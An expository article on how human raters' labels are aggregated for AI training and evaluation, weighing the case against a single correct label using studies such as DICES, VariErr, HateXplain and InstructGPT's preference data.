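# Diverse human judgements in AI training and test data, and whether they make model outputs more reliable

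## How human labels enter AI systems

Many artificial intelligence systems learn from examples that people have judged. Someone looks at a photograph and records that it shows a dog, or reads a chatbot's reply and records that it is insulting. The recorded judgement is a label, the photograph or reply is an item, and the person who judges is a rater (much of the literature writes "annotator"). Developers use labels to train models and to test them. For both purposes, they usually keep one label per item and treat it as correct, even when several raters disagreed about the item. This practice is called single ground truth.

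Some researchers argue that treating a single label as the ground truth for each item makes models less reliable, and that datasets should keep the judgements of many different people. Establishing this requires evidence that raters disagree, that a model can represent their disagreement, and that its outputs become safer or more robust as a result. Where such a benefit could arise depends on how labels are produced and used.

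### Data-centric AI

For decades, machine-learning researchers competed to build the best model for the same fixed datasets. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2022) defines data-centric AI as the reverse, in which the developer keeps the model fixed and improves the data. Better model performance then counts as evidence that the data improved. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021) had already objected to that kind of evidence, because a model's fit to a dataset doesn't show how well the dataset fits the world.

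Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, popularized the term "data-centric AI", though research on data quality is much older. In a letter to the company's readers, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he wrote the idea as "AI systems = Code + Data" and urged teams with fewer than about 10,000 examples to work on the data. The Forbes article *Andrew Ng Launches A Campaign For Data-Centric AI* reported his campaign in June 2021. In another letter, *Toward Systematic Data Engineering*, he announced a workshop on the subject for 14 December 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

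Ng judged data by their consistency, which he called "paramount". He asked whether raters draw the box around an object in the same way, and whether transcribers write down a hesitant "um" in the same way. He is surely right about tasks like these, since any sensible convention will work if everybody follows it. It is less clear how much consistency matters when raters judge whether a joke is insulting, because two raters can follow the instructions carefully and still differ. Researchers who study diverse judgements agree with Ng that data deserve the attention, but disagree with him about what to do when raters differ.

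### From one response to one label

Developers can use human raters to judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge conversations in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater saw a conversation of at most five turns, with the chatbot's last reply highlighted. Raters first checked that the conversation was legible, then answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as endorsing a brand. A rater's verdict was unsafe if any of these answers was "Yes", unsure if none was "Yes" but at least one was "Unsure", and safe if all were "No". Raters took a median of two minutes to complete the task.

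Even a single rater's verdict combines many answers under a strict rule. A rater who objects to a political remark and one who objects to dangerous advice both end up with the verdict "unsafe".

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to the same paper. Say five people judge the chatbot's answer, and three call it safe and two unsafe. The developer can now do several things with the five verdicts:

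- Majority vote gives the response the label that most of its raters chose. Here that is "safe".
- A soft label is the share of raters who chose each possible label, here 0.6 safe and 0.4 unsafe, and the developer uses these shares as the target in place of one label.
- Disaggregated labels keep all five verdicts, each under its own rater's identifier.

Anyone with the disaggregated labels can compute the other two forms, but a majority label can't be converted back, because votes of three to two and five to zero are recorded as the same label.

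Majority voting is popular because it removes raters' occasional mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a language model on people's choices between summaries, taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten raters check labels generated by a language model. On responses deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe, individual raters matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time, while the majority matched it 82.7% of the time, counting five-to-five ties as failures. Both papers measured agreement with a reference answer, so the higher figures are an improvement only if that answer is the right standard.

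Some projects send disagreements to an adjudicator instead of settling them by vote. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two raters decided whether a safety system should allow, warn about, review or refuse a request or an answer. They agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 decisions (85.5%). The other 4,032 went to adjudication, as did 932 on which the raters agreed with each other but not with a model's separate assessment. Other projects drop disputed items from the dataset. Aroyo and colleagues criticise this practice in *Data Excellence for AI* because a test made only of easy cases makes models look better than they are.

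### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. But if nearly every response is safe, two raters who answer "safe" out of habit will agree nearly all the time. An agreement statistic corrects for this by measuring how much more raters agree than they would by chance.

Take two raters who judge the same 100 responses:

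| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 responses, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater says "safe" 80 times and "unsafe" 20 times. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the responses and both "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

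κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 80% agreement here is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If the responses had been more evenly mixed, with 40 that both raters call safe, 40 that both call unsafe and the same 20 splits, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60.

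This is why raw agreement and kappa should be reported together. For one set of yes-or-no checks, *Guarding with Judgment* reports 89.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.788, which together imply a chance agreement of about one half. Krippendorff's alpha, the other statistic common in this literature, also corrects for chance agreement. It handles any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

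Both numbers depend on the instructions as well as the items. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that score responses about images, refined its instructions during pilot rounds, and the share of correctness judgements on which all three raters agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. Some of the earlier disagreement must have come from the instructions.

### Where the label goes

One use of the label is to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Developers often place a safety classifier beside a chatbot to catch harmful requests or replies. The chatbot's answer and its label "safe" become one training example among thousands, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The two raters who objected leave no trace. (A soft label would keep one, at the price of a different training target.)

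In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people grade 1,275 user requests on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. They chose requests that an earlier classifier had found hard, giving them a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. For training, they collapsed the scale to two labels, on which raters who had judged the same requests agreed with a kappa of 0.55. The new labels matched those in the older dataset that supplied the requests only 72% of the time. For the other 28%, a classifier would learn opposite answers depending on which set of labels its developer used. Because the requests were selected for difficulty, these figures are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

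The label has a second use in preference tuning, which adjusts a language model with people's ratings or choices between its responses. Here the chatbot's answer appears next to other answers to the same request. In the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, people first wrote model answers for the language model to imitate. Raters then ranked between four and nine responses to each request, and every ranking broke down into pairs with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score r. The scores translate into a prediction about raters:

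P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

About 40 contractors did this work, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. The ground truth for those comparisons was therefore one person's choice, and nothing in the data showed which ones other contractors might have judged differently.

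*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still depend heavily on this kind of human feedback but disclose little about the process, and that one major provider also uses preferences supplied by an AI system. AI-generated labels are cheap, but *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) explains that they introduce bias wherever the AI system's preferences differ from people's.

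Developers use human labels a third time to score the finished model. Raters judge a sample of its responses, and the model's score is the share they label unsafe, or the share they prefer to another model's. InstructGPT's raters chose between its responses and those of other models, and also graded quality from 1 to 7. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, calls it "perilous" to test a model with the same raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model matches those raters' judgements, but does not show whether the judgements capture what people care about.

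AI systems now do much of the scoring as well, and people check a portion of it. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in South Asian languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the responses and eighteen bilingual raters labelled a 5% sample of 3,000. Agreement between GPT-4o and the raters averaged a kappa of 0.64. Statisticians are trying to reduce the human share further. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed about 870 human labels to estimate an AI judge's agreement with people to a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. As human labels become fewer, each one matters more because it serves as the standard for many machine labels.

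### Three meanings of "reliable"

Researchers who promise more reliable AI from better labels may mean quite different things by it.

Specialists in data collection call labels reliable if collecting them again would give the same results. To test this, Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Agreement between the two rounds, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. Individual raters can thus be erratic while their average is very stable. Repeated collection does not always give such consistent results. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes one labelling task in which the agreement scores of two rounds differed by 0.21.

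Engineers use "reliability" to describe the model. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In machine learning, this usually means calibration and robustness, which *Plex* (2022) lists along with the ability to adapt to new data. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the responses it rates 70% likely to be unsafe should carry the label "unsafe". Where people disagree, one can instead check whether about 70% of them would call such a response unsafe. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance on data unlike its training data, or on inputs designed to make it fail.

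A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs a 50% probability that a response is unsafe. If half of all responses are unsafe, this classifier is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling safe responses from unsafe ones.

In the remaining sense, a system is reliable if the people affected by its outputs find them acceptable, which depends on who those people are. Ouyang and colleagues described their raters as mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and wrote that they had aligned the model to a particular group's preferences, not to human values in general.

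Labels that are reliable in one sense may not be reliable in others. In the smaller of the two DICES collections, more than a hundred people rated each conversation. Except where the vote was close, the majority label should rarely change if a similar crowd rated the conversations again, so these labels should be highly reproducible. Yet Aroyo and colleagues found that the majority disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse. Collecting the crowd's labels again would not settle who is right, and a classifier trained on them would let through many replies that the expert would have stopped.

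Calibration does not guarantee acceptable outputs either. Suppose a chatbot's users fall into two groups of equal size, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other consider a certain kind of joke unsafe. A classifier that predicts a 50% chance that a user will call such a joke unsafe is calibrated for the users as a whole, but its prediction is off by 40 percentage points for each group.

Inconsistent labels do not always make a model worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the reward model got worse when labels that raters were less confident about were removed, and that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help. InstructGPT was trained on labels from people who disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, yet new raters preferred its responses to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The new raters came from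 the same hiring firms, however, so their preferences are weak evidence of what people outside that pool would prefer.

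## The case against a single correct label

Critics of single ground truth object to what it leaves out. Their argument runs:

1. Disagreement between raters is partly systematic, so it contains information about the items or about the people judging them.
2. Combining the labels into one deletes that information.
3. A model trained on the combined labels is confident where people are divided.
4. Such a model therefore fails the people whose judgements were deleted.

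The deletion is close to a matter of arithmetic. The rest needs evidence, and the last step needs a moral premise as well.

### From "Truth Is a Lie" to NeurIPS 2023

The best-known early version comes from Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*. They had crowd workers read medical sentences with two highlighted terms and choose the relation between them, such as "treats", "causes" or "side effect". The workers kept disagreeing, and Aroyo and Welty came to blame the assumptions behind such tasks, which they listed as seven myths:

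1. One truth: every item has one correct interpretation. Workers split between "causes" and "side effect" for a sentence about gadolinium agents and a disease in kidney patients, and either reading is reasonable.
2. Disagreement is bad. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over one that mentioned a wartime shortage of antibiotics and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The disagreement picked out the vaguer sentence.
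3. Detailed guidelines help. One set of guidelines had raters record that Monica Lewinsky was located in the capital, on the strength of a sentence saying she had come "here" to get away from it.
4. One rater is enough. In many projects a single person sees over 90% of the items, but the spread of answers in these experiments settled only at 15 to 20 workers per sentence.
5. Experts are better.
6. All examples are created equal, so a model loses as much for missing a vague sentence as a clear one.
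7. Once done, forever valid. Aroyo and Welty's example is a task of identifying terrorists, where they expect the label for Osama bin Laden to have changed after 2001.

The evidence that the crowd labels better than medical experts is weaker than it looks. Averaged over twelve relations, the crowd was right 81% of the time and the experts 79%. The crowd's lead comes from one relation, "associated with", on which it scored 87% and the experts 31%. Over the other eleven, the experts scored 84% and the crowd 80%. Experts also made mistakes by relying on what they already knew. They marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease, for example, although the sentence mentioned only "the relationship" between them. Lay workers read more literally, which suited the task better.

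Aroyo and Welty's alternative, which became the CrowdTruth method, starts from an old diagram in the theory of meaning. The diagram is a triangle joining a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it. In labelling, the corners are the item, the label and the rater, and disagreement can start at any of them: the sentence may be vague, two labels may overlap, or the worker may be careless. CrowdTruth therefore scores all three. For a sentence, the score of each relation is

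score = votes for that relation / √(sum of the squared votes for every relation)

If eight workers choose "treats" and six choose "prevents", the score for "treats" is 8/√(8² + 6²) = 0.8 and the score for "prevents" is 0.6. If all fourteen choose "treats", its score is 1. A sentence's clarity is its highest score, and unclear sentences count for less in training and testing.

CrowdTruth also discards some raters. It classes workers as low quality if they regularly disagree with both the crowd as a whole and each other worker individually. This filters out careless workers, but it would also filter out a sincere worker with an unusual view that nobody else shared.

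Aroyo and Welty also claimed that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. The argument does not depend on so strong a claim, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. If consensus made something true, majority voting would be a rather good way to find the truth. They also criticise experts for seeing relations that a sentence does not express, which assumes that there is a fact about what the sentence expresses.

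*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) turned the criticism into a programme called perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, developers collect judgements from many raters but may still reduce them to one label. Even a meeting that ends in a joint verdict qualifies, as long as everyone there could express a view. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training or testing. The simplest way to do this is to include each item in the training data once for every label it received.

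Weak perspectivism still discards the disagreement, but at a later stage. Cabitza and colleagues worry that the resulting label may represent hardly anyone. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. The majority therefore overruled each radiologist on at least about 47 images. Whether that is a loss depends on why the radiologists dissented, because a vote that corrected each one's occasional mistakes would produce the same figures.

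Aroyo presented the most ambitious version of the thesis in a keynote at NeurIPS 2023. Developers must move "away from a single point of truth" and bring diverse perspectives into their data to ensure "the trust, safety and reliability of model outputs", according to the abstract (Google Research, *The Many Faces of Responsible AI*, 2023). AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) reports that she showed the audience pictures, many of them ambiguous, and asked whether each was a guitar. She argued that a statement endorsed by 95% of a crowd is more certain than one endorsed by 70%, a difference that is lost when a single expert answers "yes". She also urged researchers to collect more disputed items to test their systems, whereas the 2015 method had given such items less weight.

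By then the thesis had grown from a claim about the meaning of sentences into one about the safety of AI systems. Ambiguous pictures of guitars support only the first claim. Some researchers nevertheless treat the general point as settled. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed work from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as noise and say that this leads into a "consensus trap".

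### Error or real difference

The obvious objection is that a dataset that preserves raters' disagreements also preserves their mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged item (or a sample of them in the two largest sets) and chose the existing label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the existing label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

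Such errors can mislead developers. Larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so they did worse on those items once the labels were corrected. Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of models, but the small ResNet-18 would have outperformed the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled items had been 6% higher.

A pattern in people's disagreement is not enough to show that both sides have a point, because mistakes can also follow a pattern. People mistake tigers for cheetahs far more often than for CD players, but nobody wants a dataset to preserve "cheetah" as one perspective on what a tiger is.

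The same study also shows that label errors are hard to count. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the check, workers agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428. For 597 a majority accepted both labels, for 293 a majority accepted neither, and for 598 there was no majority. For IMDB film reviews, they agreed on a correction in only 173 of 725 cases. Northcutt and colleagues add that a correction can be wrong even when all five workers endorse it, which is a problem for majority voting and at least as much of one for the idea that truth is a kind of consensus.

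A better way to separate mistakes from real differences is to go back to the people who made the judgements. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Four trained raters labelled 500 pairs of statements on which earlier raters had disagreed. They could give a pair several labels, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

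In one pair of statements, the first says that newspaper preprints can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One rater decided that the second followed from the first, apparently by misreading cents as dollars, but all the raters, including that one, later rejected this label. Another rater chose "contradiction" and later withdrew it, although two colleagues found it sensible, which left "neither" as the only remaining label.

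| | Distinct labels on the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own authors | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of three colleagues | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

So about 15% of the labels were errors by the raters' own standards. Removing them raised agreement, but many pairs still had more than one label that a rater defended. Some raters may have withdrawn labels because they changed their minds, since they read their colleagues' explanations before judging their own. The pairs also came from a disputed collection, so the percentages would not apply to ordinary items.

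Crowd votes were a mediocre guide to these errors. Weber-Genzel et al. ranked the labels from most to least suspect and measured how near the top the errors came. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers gave an average precision of 32.5%, compared with 14.7% for a random order and 46.5% for the judgements of three colleagues. The colleagues had the advantage of reading the explanations, which neither a majority label nor a soft label records.

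Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, then reanalysed the VariErr data with methods from psychological testing. In simplified form, they treat the response of rater i to item j on occasion t as a sum:

response = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μ is the meaning that raters share, δ is the rater's stable reading of the item, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's general habits, such as strictness, and σ is temporary noise, such as tiredness. If a task has one correct answer, δ is zero and disagreement should come mainly from difficult items. If several readings coexist, disagreement should depend on which raters and pairs of raters are involved.

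Chew and colleagues modelled which judges accepted whose explanations in VariErr. The standard deviation was 0.97 between items, 1.08 between judges, and 0.48 between pairings of author and judge. They conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared one. This conclusion seems a little too strong. Items varied nearly as much as judges did, there were only four judges, and a difference between judges may mean only that some approve explanations more readily. Variation between pairings is the best sign of distinct readings, and it was the smallest of the three. Chew and colleagues also warn that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut, or because both are novices.

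So disagreement is partly systematic, and some of it remains after a serious attempt to remove mistakes. How much of it is worth keeping depends on the task.

### What voting does to a model's confidence

Majority voting keeps only the most common label for each item, so it discards disagreement among raters. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later account of CrowdTruth, adds that small groups of raters often fail to capture the range of opinion even before their labels are combined.

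It is less obvious that a model trained on majority labels must be overconfident. Suppose that 60% of people find a certain type of joke offensive, and that a classifier cannot tell one such joke from another. If one randomly chosen rater labels each joke, about 60% of the jokes get the label "offensive", and a well-trained classifier will output 60%, which is exactly right. If three raters vote on each joke, the share labelled "offensive" becomes

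0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With five raters it is 68%, and with 101 raters about 98%. So majority voting does create false confidence, but the effect is small with the usual three raters and grows as raters are added. A developer who recruits a hundred people and takes the majority, as weak perspectivism allows, gets a worse estimate of how divided people are than one who asks a single person about each joke.

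*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tests for overconfidence in models trained on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind current chatbots. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged these outputs into one prediction.

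| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers, on posts split between hate and offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The bottom row supports the claim that the model trained on majority labels is overconfident. When three raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive", an answer is wrong if at most one of them chose that label. The model's average confidence in such answers was 0.71.

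But majority voting does not seem to be the main cause of the high confidence. The model trained on soft labels did not use majority votes, and its confidence was still 0.648. The figure for separate outputs may be much lower partly because averaging reduces confidence whenever the outputs differ, whether because the raters really disagree or because some outputs were trained on only 50 posts. The comparison is also limited to wrong answers, which tends to make any model look overconfident, so it would help to know the models' confidence on all the split posts.

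Muhumuza and colleagues put more weight on the fall in accuracy from about 80% to 58%, which none of their training methods repaired. They conclude that the remedy must lie in how people label the data. This doesn't follow. They scored all three models against the majority label, and on a post that splits two to one the raters themselves match that label only two times in three. A model that had learned to represent the minority's view would get no credit for it. (Scores against majority labels can also overstate how well a model serves individual people.)

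Their claim that disagreement "concentrates" on the line between hate and offensive speech needs a similar discount. Of 950 disputed test posts, 405 (42.6%) split between those two labels. If raters confused all three pairs of labels equally often, the figure would be about a third. The significance test that accompanies the claim addresses another question, namely whether the rate of disagreement differs between hateful, offensive and normal posts. (It does: 50.5%, 67.9% and 35.5%.)

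The study's most persuasive evidence comes from the words that HateXplain's raters highlighted to justify their labels. On posts where raters split between hate and offensive, pairs who chose different labels shared an average of 58.6% of the words that either had highlighted, about the same as the 56.8% for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still disagreed. These disagreements look more like different thresholds for hate than careless reading, although the overlap doesn't rule out carelessness, since a careless reader can also spot a slur.

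### Whom the model fails

The "minority values" in the paper's title are harder to find in its data. HateXplain contains no information about who the raters were, so the minority is just whichever of a post's three raters was outvoted, and that rater may be in the majority on the next post.

Suppose majority voting overrules every rater on 15% of posts, with a different random selection for each rater. Everyone is then overruled sometimes, and no group has a special complaint. But if it overrules members of one community on half the posts about that community, and hardly ever overrules anyone else, the model fails that community, even if the overall rate is still 15%. We can distinguish these cases only if the data identify the raters, or at least their groups.

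Outvoting a minority is not always unfair, even when the minority is persistent, because a platform has to leave a post up or take it down, and somebody will object either way. Developers can use disaggregated labels to see who would object, but must still decide whose objection should win, which depends on such things as who bears the harm. The labels can help a system recognise cases where people disagree and pass them to a person, as Muhumuza and colleagues recommend. They also propose using a graded scale of harm and recruiting raters from the communities that hateful posts target, with proper pay, warnings and mental-health support because the work is distressing. Their experiment did not test any of these changes.

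### One rule, one fact

Developers sometimes have good reason to want a single answer to a contested question. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records what raters believe, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one belief set out in guidelines. A researcher who studies attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, but a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones, because users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone.

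To show the effect of different instructions, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

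| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected statistic for many raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Good instructions removed most of the disagreement. Aroyo and Welty would reply that guidelines merely "perfume" agreement scores by forcing people into choices they don't believe in. That is a serious fault in a survey of opinion, but a content policy is meant to have raters apply the same rule whether or not they agree with it, as a referee should with the offside rule. The guidelines also make the chosen belief public, so people can challenge it. Diverse opinions then matter most when somebody writes the rule, and a rule written without the people it affects can fail them however consistently raters apply it.

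The control group's instructions sounded like a rule, but its members agreed no more than people who were giving their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues believe that most datasets for subjective language tasks have the same problem, since their creators neither encouraged personal judgement nor did enough to prevent it. The case against a single correct label is strongest for such data, because a majority label neither measures people's opinions nor applies a policy.

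Questions of fact are different because they have correct answers. Chew and colleagues give the example of two raters checking the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The rater with medical knowledge always says "true", while the other always says "false". Their disagreement is systematic, so it would show up in the data just as a difference in values would. But the claim is true. Recruiting a hundred more people without medical knowledge would not change that, and a soft label from such a crowd would train a model to be confidently wrong.

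Perspectivists include factual fields such as medicine in their programme. In an earlier version of the perspectivism paper, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) cite studies that report a kappa of only 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia (restricted blood supply) from brain recordings. They are right that a single label hides this uncertainty from anyone who uses the data. But a patient either has ischaemia or does not, and the labels are evidence about that fact. Cabitza and colleagues add that on hard cases most raters may be wrong and the real experts may be in the minority. This is a good reason to keep minority labels, but it assumes that there is a correct answer and that the minority has found it.

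### Where the argument applies

The case against a single correct label is strongest when a developer wants to predict people's reactions, such as whether a joke will insult those who hear it, because deleting some of the reactions makes the measurement worse. This reasoning does not apply to questions with a checkable answer, conventions such as how to draw a box around an object, or policies an organisation has chosen to enforce. Several raters are still useful in those tasks because their disagreements reveal mistakes and unclear instructions, but the goal is to resolve the disagreements.

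Raters may disagree about an ambiguous sentence or a difficult diagnosis. Their disagreement is a useful warning that the item is hard or has several readings, but the share of raters who chose a label is not necessarily the probability that the label is true. To learn more from the disagreement, a developer needs to know something about the raters' reasons or expertise.

Chatbot safety is awkward to label because it combines questions of fact, policy and personal reaction. Among the questions behind a DICES verdict, misinformation is largely a matter of fact and brand endorsement a matter of company policy, while personal reactions count for much more in judging harmful content and unfair bias. If 40 raters in 100 call a reply unsafe, some may have got a fact wrong, some may have read an unclear policy differently, and others may have found the reply hurtful. A developer should correct the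 raters who got the fact wrong, rewrite the unclear policy, and listen to those who found the reply hurtful. The developer can tell these groups apart only by checking their answers to the individual questions.

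## Building datasets with many and varied raters

To find out whose judgements a majority label overrules, a developer needs many raters per item and some information about each rater. Ordinary labelling projects rarely collect either. Several research teams have now built datasets with both, and what we can learn from them depends on which items the teams included, which raters they recruited and what they asked. DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations cited several times already, is a good example of how such a dataset is built.

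### DICES step by step

Aroyo and colleagues first drew two samples from a corpus of about 8,000 deliberately provocative conversations with a chatbot. DICES-990 has 990 conversations, spread across three levels of provocation. DICES-350 has 350, half already labelled "unsafe" and half "safe". About 22% concern race and 14% politics, though experts judged more than 40% of the conversations benign, mostly banter. These samples give raters plenty to disagree about, but they can't show how often the chatbot gives unsafe responses in ordinary use.

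The plan for DICES-350 was to recruit 120 raters in the United States, ten in each of 12 demographic groups. Each group combined one of three age ranges (Gen Z, millennials, and Generation X or older) with one of four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Making the groups equal in size makes it possible to compare groups that would have only a handful of people in a random sample of the same size.

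The 123 recruited raters did not quite match the planned demographic mix. 56 were Gen Z instead of the planned 40, and 16 described themselves as multiracial, a group the plan did not include. Raters reported their demographics only after finishing the work, which may be why the imbalance remained.

Each rater answered the same 16 safety questions about all 350 conversations, with an "other" option for concerns that the list missed. At the median pace of two minutes per conversation, this comes to nearly 12 hours of work per person. Because everyone judged every conversation, differences between groups can't be due to their having seen different ones. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

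Then Aroyo and colleagues looked for careless raters. They checked how often each person had finished a conversation in less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, and whether anyone had given every conversation the same label. They removed 19 people, which left 104. Subtracting the final pool from the original one shows whom the filter removed:

| DICES-350 raters | Recruited | Removed | Kept |
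|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 57 |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 47 |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 49 |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| Generation X or older | 31 | 4 | 27 |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 23 |
| Latino | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| White | 30 | 5 | 25 |

Each row of the released data records one rater's judgement of one conversation. It includes the rater's identifier, gender, racial or ethnic group and age group, along with the text of the conversation, the time the rater took, their answer to each question and their overall verdict. Of the 36,400 verdicts from the 104 remaining raters, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

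DICES-990 includes raters from a second country but is less controlled, because each rater judged only some of the conversations. It had 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 safety questions.

With the usual three to five raters, the label of a divisive reply depends far more on who is asked than with a large pool. Researchers can measure this effect by repeatedly drawing five of the 104 raters and checking how much the label would vary in an ordinary project.

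Estimates from a large pool become less precise once the pool is divided into groups. If 40% of a group would call a reply unsafe, an estimate from the 25 White raters will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The 12 planned subgroups had fewer than eight people each on average, and an estimate from eight people will typically be off by about 17 points. So DICES-350 is very good at showing how divided people are about one conversation, fairly good at comparing broad groups, and poor at showing what a subgroup such as older Asian raters thinks of a particular reply. Comparisons across all 350 conversations average out some of this error, but they still depend on the same few people in each subgroup.

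### What later datasets changed

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image an AI model generated from it. The pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that lead to harmful images. Rastogi and colleagues combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups into 30 demographic groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After quality checks, 637 raters remained.

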